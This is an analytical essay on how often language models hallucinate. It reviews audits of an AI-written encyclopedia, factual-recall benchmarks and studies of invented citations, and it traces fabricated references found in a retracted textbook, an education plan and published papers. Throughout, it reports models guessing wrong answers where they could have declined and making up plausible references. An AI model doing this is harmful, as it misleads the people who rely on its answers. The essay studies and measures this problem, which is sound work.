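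They also point out that Wikipedia covers fewer of the distant subjects, but that can't be the direct cause because the rates in the table include only subjects Wikipedia covers. A more likely cause is that its entries on distant subjects are shorter and can't be used to confirm or refute as many claims.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, a later paper about the encyclopedia's website, are more cautious. They write that an unverifiable claim may be obscure knowledge or "plausible hallucination", and that the evidence cannot tell which. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. If q is the share of unverifiable claims that are in fact false, then:

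actual false rate = measured false rate + q × unverifiable rate

| Unverifiable claims that are false (q) | One link from the seed | Random sample | Six links from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% |

Among the claims that could be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia, a little under 2% were false. If the unverifiable claims are false at the same rate, the original interpretation holds. But if a quarter of them are false, the model makes about four times as many false claims at six links as at one, and the false rate only appears flat in the audit.

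The best evidence that q is well above 2% comes from the first paper, which reports the audit. Saeed and Razniewski took 1,000 subjects that all three models had written about and checked each model's articles against Wikipedia. The true rate was 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, 85.8% for DeepSeek and 79.1% for Llama. The precision figures imply that about 10% of GPT-5-mini's claims and about 17% of Llama's were unverifiable. The subjects and the evidence were the same for each model, so gaps in Wikipedia cannot by themselves explain the difference. Llama may have picked more obscure truths, but Wikipedia also refuted more of its claims, so invention is the likelier explanation for at least part of the difference.

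There are other reasons to suspect errors. Facts that Wikipedia omits are probably rare in the training text too, and models are more likely to get rare facts wrong. The prompt also required several sections and about 700 words, even if the model had little information about the topic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual ways of grading models reward them for guessing when they are uncertain.

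An invented detail is also very hard to refute. If GPT-5-mini credits a minor chemist with a prize he never won, no biography will say that he didn't win it, so the judge has to answer "insufficient". The check is better at catching a wrong date, because the right date is usually on record. It may miss articles on nonexistent subjects altogether, because the rates exclude the 122 subjects with neither a Wikipedia entry nor usable web pages, and any wholly invented subject would probably be among them.

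None of this gives a value for q. People with access to a good library could estimate it by looking up a few hundred of the unverifiable claims. Until someone does, 1.2% is best read as the share of claims that Wikipedia contradicts, and the share that is false could be several times higher.

### A small judge and ten claims

Even the 1.2% depends on verdicts from GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model the project used because the audit involved thousands of claims. To test the model, Saeed and Razniewski gave a human annotator 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 with each label. The annotator agreed with 87.9% of the "supported" verdicts, 81.8% of the "refuted" ones and 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones.

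They argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, since the annotator labeled 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. These figures can't all be right. If the annotator agreed with 81.8% of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, or 27 claims, the annotator's total for that label must be at least 27, not 24.

Even if the errors cancelled in the sample, they might not cancel in the encyclopedia. The sample had equal numbers of each label, but in the encyclopedia "supported" verdicts outnumber "refuted" ones by more than 50 to 1, so a small error rate among "supported" verdicts can outweigh all the "refuted" ones. The annotator rejected four of the 33 "supported" verdicts. If one of those four claims was false, and the same proportion held throughout the random sample, it would add about 2 percentage points to the false rate, more than the 1.2% that the audit reported. The annotator also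 saw only the evidence that the judge had seen, so the test measures how well the judge interprets evidence, not whether the unverifiable claims are true.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives another reason for doubt. With the same article-writing settings, 500 articles from a run of 5,000 had a false rate of 4.5%, a true rate of 89.5% and an unverifiable rate of 6.0%. A run that short stays close to the seed, which would explain the high true rate but not the false rate, since articles two or three links from Bush had a false rate of about 1% in the main audit. In the smaller experiment, having GPT-5-mini write a sheet of facts before each article lowered the false rate to 3.6%, while giving the model a larger reasoning budget raised it to 8.2%.

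Another limitation is that the judge chooses at most ten claims to extract from each article. GPT-5-mini's articles average 885 words in the sample that Saeed and Razniewski used to compare the models, and an article of that length may well contain 60 claims or more. If the judge draws mostly on the opening paragraph, where an encyclopedia puts the best-known facts, the rates will make the rest of the article look more accurate than it is. Even at a false rate of 1.2%, an article with 60 independent claims would have about an even chance of containing at least one error. Every extracted claim must also be about the article's subject, so a mistake about something mentioned in passing usually goes unchecked.

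GPT-5-mini's articles on 1,000 popular subjects had a higher true rate on the same ten-claim check than articles in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### What the newest models recall without search

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of unverifiable claims. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put together 6,000 of them on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, the humanities and software engineering. A model has to answer from memory, and it may decline. Their employer, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes three measures:

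accuracy = correct answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right. A rate of 70% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 70% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest, not that 70% of all its answers were wrong.

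Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an October version that leaves out questions most models had come to answer correctly, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which is roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share, called the hallucination rate, is 11%. Its net score then implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong, so it came first because it gave far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1, although it also gave fewer correct ones.

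Newer versions of a model aren't always more careful. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The two changes cancelled out in the net score. A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean a model knows much. The tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* list from September, presumably because it declined nearly everything it couldn't answer.

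OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that September list with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. The questions have changed since, so its score can't be compared with Gemini 4 Carbon's 54. A limited search found no comparable score for the newest versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* covers coding, research and office work but doesn't include a test of factual recall without search.

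These questions are deliberately hard, so Fable 5.1's 22% doesn't predict how accurate an encyclopedia article would be, since a model writing one can keep to the facts it recalls best. The result is still relevant to LLMpedia's unverifiable claims, because Fable 5.1, a far stronger model than GPT-5-mini, usually gave a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one. Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can decline to answer instead, but a prompt that requires six sections and 700 words on every subject gives a model little chance to do so.

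## Ten models asked for citations, and why they invent them

Invented citations ought to be easier to count than invented facts, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't, while an encyclopedia claim that no source confirms may still be true. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references and reports that 11.4% to 56.8% of the citations were hallucinated, depending on the model. These rates are hard to interpret because they combine papers recalled from memory with papers chosen from a list, and invented papers with real ones that the model described wrongly.

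### What counted as a hallucination

Naser chose small and medium-sized models and left out those that specialise in reasoning. The 101 topics came from structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. They included the seismic retrofit of masonry buildings and the design of mRNA vaccines. Each model answered every prompt three times, without a search engine.

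A program looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It scored each one out of 100 for how closely its title, authors and year matched a record. Naser counted citations scoring 80 or more as real and the rest as hallucinated. The last column shows the rates with a cut-off of 65 instead.

| Model | Citations | Hallucinated (cut-off 80) | Hallucinated (cut-off 65) |
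|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

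The cut-off matters this much because most failed citations came close to passing. Of those below 80, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. When another model searched the web for 75 citations in that range, it classified 71 as real papers. A further 31% scored between 50 and 64, which Naser describes as corrupted versions of real titles. About 11% bore little or no resemblance to any record. Most of the "hallucinated" citations are therefore altered citations, or correct ones that the program matched badly. The last column better indicates how many are fabricated.

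### Recalled from memory or chosen from a list

Some prompts told the model to recall at least eight papers on a topic, while others told it to choose five from a supplied list. A model that chooses from a list has little opportunity to invent anything, but the rates in the table cover both tasks.

This affects the audit's best-known comparison, in which Naser reports a hallucination rate of 74.1% when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for seminal work. The rate for all 69,557 citations is 41.7%, but it would have to lie between those two figures if they covered every citation. They must describe a subset with a much higher rate, almost certainly the recall prompts, although Naser doesn't state this. The chi-squared value reported for the comparison fits roughly 23,000 citations, fewer than the recall prompts should have produced, so the two rates may not cover all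 the recalled papers.

The number of responses implies that each model received 606 list prompts, which would yield 3,030 choices. If GPT-4o-mini made all of them and they all matched a record, its failure rate on the papers it recalled from memory was:

cut-off 80: 3,542 / (7,824 − 3,030) ≈ 74%

cut-off 65: 1,305 / (7,824 − 3,030) ≈ 27%

The published 45.3% therefore understates how often GPT-4o-mini fails to recall a reference correctly and overstates how often it makes one up. GPT-5-mini's 11.4% is even harder to interpret, because the model gave only 3,555 citations in total and most of them may have come from the lists. Its low rate may be due as much to recalling few papers as to recalling them well.

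### Recent work, larger models and newer models

All ten models did worse, by 12 to 24 percentage points, when asked for recent work, meaning advances from 2020 to 2025. Some papers from those years came out after a model's training text was collected, and others were so recent that there had been little time for other texts to mention them.

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 33.5%, compared with 49.4% for Scout, and GPT-5-mini's was 11.4%, compared with 23.3% for GPT-5-nano. Both differences remain at the lower cut-off.

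Newer models did not always fabricate citations less often. OpenAI's fabrication rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, though part of that drop may be because GPT-5-mini gave fewer citations. Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have filtered academic material out of the training text or may not have tested citations during development, but has no evidence to confirm either explanation.

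Naser also reports that no model gave a formal citation unasked in 3,030 responses, and concludes that requests for citations cause the hallucinations. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because its prompts included an explicit instruction not to cite papers, authors or references. The result shows that all ten models can follow such an instruction, but not what they would do if a teacher asked for a handout without mentioning references.

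### Agreement between models as a filter

Real papers tended to turn up in several models' answers, while invented ones rarely did. The share of titles that matched a record was 16.5% when only one model gave the title, 87.4% when two did, and 95.6% when three or more did. Repeating a prompt showed a similar pattern. Citations that a model gave in only one of three attempts were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice.

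Two models trained on much the same text can both learn the title of a famous paper, but they are unlikely to invent the same title because there are so many possible ones. A user can apply the filter without access to any database, but has to run the prompt several times.

The 95.6% may be too high, however. Naser doesn't state whether the calculation leaves out the list prompts, and models that receive the same list of real papers will agree on real papers. The filter also discards the one title in six that was real although only one model gave it. Those are likely to be less famous works, which are the hardest for a student to find elsewhere. Agreement between models is also evidence only that a paper exists, not that it supports the statement it is cited for.

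### Why another test found rates of 14% to 95%

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid citations ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Half of the runs requested web search through a third-party service that may not have turned it on properly. Without search, the range was almost the same, at 14.7% to 95.3%.

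The definition of an invalid citation explains some of the difference from Naser's rates. Xu and her co-workers compared only titles, and accepted a citation if its title was more than 90% similar to a real one, even if the authors and year were wrong. Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3.1. Its rate of invalid citations in Xu's study was 14.2%, about half of Naser's strict rate (28.9%) and almost the same as Naser's looser rate (14.0%).

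Llama 4 Maverick was also in both studies, but it did worse here, with 45.8% against Naser's 33.5%. The most likely reason is the prompt, which required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references related to a given paper and ruled out apologies, explanations and empty lists. A model that could recall only six relevant papers had to produce at least four more. The prompt also specified "realistic and credible references", which comes close to an instruction to make them up. GPT-5 had a rate of 50.9% under these conditions. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, gave no valid references on artificial intelligence, mostly because it made up titles by combining words from the example paper in the prompt.

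Rates also depended on the field. They averaged 28.8% for computational linguistics and 80.2% for digital libraries. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 2.6% in computer vision but 52.5% in "other" computer science. Naser also found differences between fields, from 26.6% in AI and language processing to 50.1% in structural engineering. Xu's choice of models also widened the range, since the five highest rates all came from models designed to be small or cheap to run.

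The oldest widely cited figures define fabrication more narrowly. Naser summarises a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. In that study, 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. The closest equivalents in Naser's audit are the rates at the lower cut-off. At that cut-off, half of the ten models had rates of at least 18%, even with the list prompts included. So the smaller models of 2025 were not clearly better than GPT-4 was two years earlier, although the prompts differed too much for a firm comparison.

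### A form that is easy to imitate

Language models learn the rules for formatting a reference almost perfectly from the millions of bibliographies in their training data. They learn the facts in a reference less reliably, because those facts don't follow from rules. For example, a paper's title doesn't determine the page on which it starts.

In one example from *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), GPT-4.1 was asked for papers on a method of grouping customers by their purchases and produced a correctly formatted reference to an article that doesn't exist. Niimi traced some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal to different real publications. GPT-4.1 had invented the rest of the title and the numbers.

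*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, describes a similar case. The researchers asked three chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. The chatbots gave three different titles, all plausible for a computer science dissertation and all wrong. They also gave three different years, and two named the wrong university.

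The paper connects this with a simpler task, which is telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of references, half of them real and half picked at random from all the plausible false ones. Someone sorts the pile with the model's own probabilities, accepting each reference that the model is more likely to write than a random choice among the false ones would be. The paper proves that, for a model before any further training:

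rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − (number of valid outputs / number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and training tends to make δ small. The formula works because the model is relatively likely to write any false reference that the sorter accepts. A model that cannot tell real references from plausible fakes will therefore write fake ones.

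Xu and colleagues tested something close to this by showing 13 models 100 references each, half of them valid, and asking which were real. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than random guessing. But the set was hard, because the invalid references came from published papers, where authors and reviewers had already missed them. The models also answered in words, so the test didn't measure the probabilities that the theorem is about.

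### Details that appear only once

The paper's other main theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern. Suppose every question asks for the first page of a particular article. The theorem assumes that:

- each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions
- the training text contains N examples, each of which gives the right answer or declines to answer
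- people later ask the questions with the same frequencies as in the training text
- there is only one way to write each answer

A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training text. The singleton rate is:

sr = number of singletons / N

If E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99% the model's error rate satisfies:

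error rate ≥ sr − 2 / E − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here is an example with invented numbers. The training text mentions the first pages of articles 100 million times, and 30 million of those mentions are the only one for their article. First pages range from 1 to 1,000, so there are 999 wrong answers to each question. Then:

error rate ≥ 0.300 − 0.002 − 0.015 − δ = 0.283 − δ

If δ is close to zero, the model will give a wrong page at least 28% of the time. The paper also shows that some calibrated model can have an error rate very close to the singleton rate, so the theorem can't explain an error rate much above 30% in this example. The bound is useful only for large amounts of text. With 10,000 mentions instead of 100 million, the term containing N would be 0.90, and the bound would fall below zero.

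The argument holds even if the model perfectly remembers all 30 million singletons, the facts it saw only once. The singleton rate matters because, by Alan Turing's estimate, the share of a sample made up of things seen only once is roughly the chance that the next thing will be new. In the example, about 30% of questions will concern an article whose first page never appeared in the training text, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing each correctly. Bibliographies contain page numbers and hardly ever an admission that the author couldn't find one, so a model that matches the frequencies in such text will guess a number.

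### How far the theorem applies to citations

Page numbers fit the assumptions fairly well, but other parts of a reference fit less well because they follow patterns. A journal's volume number usually goes up by one each year, and researchers tend to publish repeatedly on the same subject. A model can use such patterns to correctly guess some details it hasn't seen.

A more serious difficulty is that people rarely ask for the first page of a named article. They ask for eight papers on bridge design, which has thousands of right answers, so a model can list the works it has learned best. The models Naser tested did tend to choose famous papers. The works that matched a record had a median of 359 to about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in those fields have 50 to 100. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for such a request. It becomes relevant when the famous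 papers run out, or when the model has to complete the details of a paper it has barely seen.

An earlier form of the bound appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, which gives non-existent article titles as an example of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of that bound guarantees nothing once the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. Avoiding this requires another assumption about the probabilities of facts. The objection doesn't directly apply to the 2025 theorem, where the term that depends on N shrinks as the text grows.

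Finally, the theorem covers models trained only to predict text, whereas people use chatbots that have had further training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) state this limit in the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On its web page about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer.

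### Famous papers and familiar topics

If rarity causes the errors, models should make fewer of them on frequently cited papers. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checking all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 were fabricated. Among the real papers, the similarity between the generated reference and the true one rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75).

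Niimi also compared references above and below the median citation count, and the more cited half scored about 72% higher for accuracy. This is weaker evidence because the comparison included all 100 references. An invented paper has no citations, so fabricated references would have fallen into the less cited half automatically.

Niimi estimates from the curve that GPT-4.1 starts to recall references instead of assembling them once a paper has around 90 citations, and that it reproduces them almost word for word above about 1,250. The second threshold has clear exceptions. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, journal and pages for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which has more than 12,000 citations.

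Models also invent fewer citations on familiar topics. Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depressive disorder but 28 to 29% on less well-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. The differences between fields fit this pattern, since AI researchers put far more of their work online for free than structural engineers do.

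Xu and colleagues found that the share of invalid references rose with the stated year of publication, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025. Recent papers may be harder to recall, but the share would also rise if models tend to put recent dates on the papers they invent. Naser's comparison avoids this problem because the prompt set the period.

Rarity also helps explain why some parts of a reference are more reliable than others. Authors often mention a paper's title and first author in their text but give its volume and pages only in the bibliography. In Niimi's sample, titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than journals and co-authors did. The accuracy of the year hardly depended on citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model picks a year when the topic was popular. Earlier studies summarised in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing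 Agents* (2026) found titles the most accurate part and DOIs the least. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found author names the least accurate part in every model it tested, perhaps because full author lists are long and other writers usually shorten them.

But rarity can't be the only cause. In Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 got the title wrong for a paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that had 19,612 citations. Goodfellow's team had published two famous papers with nearly identical titles, and other researchers had written surveys with similar wording. The model seems to have blended them. More mentions would not necessarily prevent such a mistake, because the similar papers would be mentioned more too.

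### Tests that reward a guess

A model could still leave out a reference when it lacks the information to give one, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual tests discourage this. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

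The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 30% chance of giving the right reference would lose 1.8 points on average by answering, so it would do better to leave the reference out.

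Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a precaution much like Naser's repetition filter, in which the model answered twice and declined if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the precaution improved every model's score. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

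The experiment shows that ordinary scoring favours guessing and that strong models guess too much, but not how much of the guessing comes from the tests. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 came out within months of each other, when developers were using much the same tests. Yet Naser found that one did better than its predecessor and the other did worse, so other choices in training must also matter.

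The citation studies pressured the models to guess. Naser's recall prompt required at least eight papers, while also instructing the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. Niimi's prompt allowed GPT-4.1 to leave uncertain details blank, but most of its references still contained wrong details.

Both audits used models that are now old or were never the strongest available, so current ones may well recall references better. Tests of factual recall without search suggest that models still guess, though how often now varies a great deal. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy on AA-Omniscience in April 2026, at 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, so it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate on the October version was only 11%. The test covers single facts, though, and a model that declines to give a date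 might still invent the last three references in a list of ten.

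## Fabricated citations in a machine learning textbook and in published papers

In the tests described so far, nobody corrected the models' references. Before a textbook or journal article is published, its author, an editor and often outside reviewers can check the references. Fabricated citations are much rarer in these publications, but some are still published, and their number has grown quickly since 2024.

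### A textbook on machine learning

In April 2025, Springer Nature, an academic publisher, released *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced* by Govindakumar Madhavan, the head of SeaportAi. A researcher learned from a Google Scholar alert that the book cited him. It credited him with several works that do not exist, and he wrote to Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research.

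Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations* (2025) describes a check of 18 of the book's 46 citations. Two thirds of the 18 either did not exist or had substantial errors. Dimitris Kalles of the Hellenic Open University confirmed that he had not written the work listed under his name, so that citation was fabricated. Two others were altered citations of real works. Yehuda Dar of Ben-Gurion University had written the paper listed under his name, but the book said it appeared in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* when it was only a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review. The book cited the textbook *Deep Learning* correctly except for a section, supposedly on pages 194 to 201, that co-author Aaron Courville said doesn't seem to exist.

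Madhavan has not confirmed that he used a language model. When Retraction Watch asked him, he didn't answer the question and said it is hard to determine reliably whether a text is AI-generated. The evidence that he used one is circumstantial, but ordinary carelessness rarely leads someone to cite nonexistent papers under the names of real researchers. Springer Nature requires authors to declare any AI use beyond basic copy editing, and the book had no such declaration.

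Two weeks after the first report, Springer Nature confirmed that it was retracting the book. Readers had accessed it 3,782 times by 26 June, according to Retraction Watch, and the University of Melbourne's library had removed it from its catalogue by mid-July after an ecologist there complained. In the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations*, the publisher wrote that it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, which it listed, and no longer had confidence in the book's reliability. Madhavan had not stated whether he agreed with the retraction. The 25 include 12 that Retraction Watch had already found, so the list probably contains both altered citations, like Dar's, and invented ones. The number of cited works that don't exist may therefore be somewhat lower than 25.

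### A second book and a plan for schools

The second Springer Nature book, *Social, Ethical and Legal Aspects of Generative AI*, was published in June 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1309*. Blakely (2025) reported in the *Times* article *Publisher under fire after ‘fake’ citations found in AI ethics guide* that dozens of the book's citations appear to be invented, including some to journals that do not exist. A limited search found no retraction notice for the book, so this account relies on the newspaper's check.

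A ten-year plan for schools, colleges and the university in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador also cited sources that don't exist. The plan, which makes 110 recommendations, came out on 28 August 2025 (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Education Accord NL Available to the Public*, 2025). Within weeks, reporters had found at least 15 citations to nonexistent articles and documents. *Newfoundland's 10-year Education Action Plan Cites Sources That Don't Exist* (Price, 2025) collects the coverage. One of the 15 is for *Schoolyard Games*, a 2008 film attributed to Canada's National Film Board, which never made it. The same citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide as an example of how to format a reference, and the guide's first page warns that many of its citations are fictitious. If a language model wrote the entry in the plan, it may have reproduced the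 guide's made-up example rather than inventing a source.

*Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that the education minister at the time said only 15 of 450 sources, or about 3%, were false, and argued that this did not affect the plan's credibility. That count includes only the false sources people had found by then. The plan also recommended teaching students and educators about AI, including its ethics.

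Here, unlike in the textbook case, officials attributed the errors to AI. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that, after a change of government, the education department called the AI-generated citations unacceptable, hired an editing firm to check every reference and promised a corrected version in the new year. The plan's two co-chairs, both professors of education, had told the broadcaster CBC that they didn't know where the errors arose and could only assume it was within the government.

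Retraction Watch reports that editors of a higher education journal co-wrote a published editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors.

All these cases came to light because somebody happened to look, so they can't show how common the problem is.

### Counting the excess over 2022

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025 for fabricated citations. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of full-text articles.

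A program checked only the title of each reference. It searched for the title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then set aside references to news stories, government reports and other non-academic sources, and extracted garbled titles again, which left 1.54% unmatched. The program searched Google Scholar for the rest. It accepted a work with no record of its own there as real if at least three other entries cited it.

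Some references still had no match, but many of those were real. A paper in a small Portuguese journal may be missing from every index, and a program can misread a title. So Zhao and her co-workers did not label any single reference as fabricated. They assumed that such failures would have continued at their old rate, and counted only the increase since November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. As Zhao and colleagues explain in their supplement, the calculation also allows for the journal named in each reference, so that a shift towards poorly indexed journals would not look like fabrication. If ε is the increase in the unmatched rate for a month and R is the number of references that month, then:

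estimated fabricated citations = R × ε

| Collection | References checked | Estimated fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (medicine, biology) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

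The PubMed Central references are a 10% sample, and the monthly number is evidently scaled up to the whole archive. The four collections have an estimated 146,932 fabricated citations for all of 2025. The data end in August, so the estimate for the last four months is projected from a curve fitted to the earlier months.

The obvious weakness of this estimate is that it assumes nothing else changed after 2022. If AI search tools led authors to cite more real but obscure papers, the unmatched rate would rise without any fabrication. To test this, eight students looked up 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections by hand. In all four, the share that did not exist agreed with the estimate within the margin of error. That margin is wide with samples of 100, but the check rules out the possibility that most of the increase is an artefact.

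Few of the affected papers cite many invented works. Most of the growth came from papers in which less than a tenth of the references were unmatched. The rates were higher among small teams and in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. This is consistent with authors taking some references from a model and not looking them all up. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey in *GHOSTCITE* in which 41.5% of 97 researchers said they copy reference entries without checking them.

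Peer review removed few of the fabricated citations. Zhao and her colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained. On arXiv, where moderators screen submissions without reviewing them in full, an estimated 78.8% got through. A journal's influence is also a poor guide to its rate of fabricated citations. Among biomedical journals, the most influential tenth had clearly lower rates and the least influential tenth clearly higher ones, but rates for the rest varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

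### One biomedical paper in 277

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues looked for individual fabricated references in 2.47 million open-access papers that PubMed Central received between January 2023 and February 2026. They published the audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The program used a reference's identifier to fetch a record from PubMed or Crossref, then compared that record with the title and other details in the reference. If they disagreed and several filters did not explain the mismatch, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classified the reference as having the wrong identifier if the title appeared in any of them, and as fabricated if it appeared in none.

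Of 97.1 million references checked this way, 4,046 were fabricated. They appeared in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Most of the affected papers (2,564, or 91%) had only one or two, but in a 2025 paper on a technique in urological surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

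Both audits found that the steep rise began in mid-2024. Topaz and his colleagues note that papers written with the help of ChatGPT would have started to appear in large numbers around then, given the usual delay between submission and publication. But they couldn't establish the cause. They also found signs of paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts), which may have become more active over the same period.

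In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but said the letter reporting them gave too little detail about the AI system and its validation on 500 records.

### Why the two audits disagree

Both teams examined open-access papers in PubMed Central, yet Zhao's estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the number that Topaz found in more than three years. To compare the rates per citation, one first needs the number of references that Topaz checked in an average paper:

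97.1 million / 2.47 million ≈ 39.3 references per paper

In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, so:

Topaz: 51.3 / (10,000 × 39.3) ≈ 0.013% of citations

Zhao: 0.27% of citations

0.27 / 0.013 ≈ 21

Dividing by all 126 million references in Topaz's papers, including those the program didn't check, raises the ratio to about 27. The true ratio is therefore around 25, and perhaps higher, because Zhao's rate is from August and Topaz's is from a later quarter, when fabrication was more common.

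Most of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz left out. According to Practical Neurology, the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so Topaz's program could catch a fabricated reference only if a model, an author or a publisher's software had attached another paper's identifier to it. Zhao searched by title and so didn't need an identifier.

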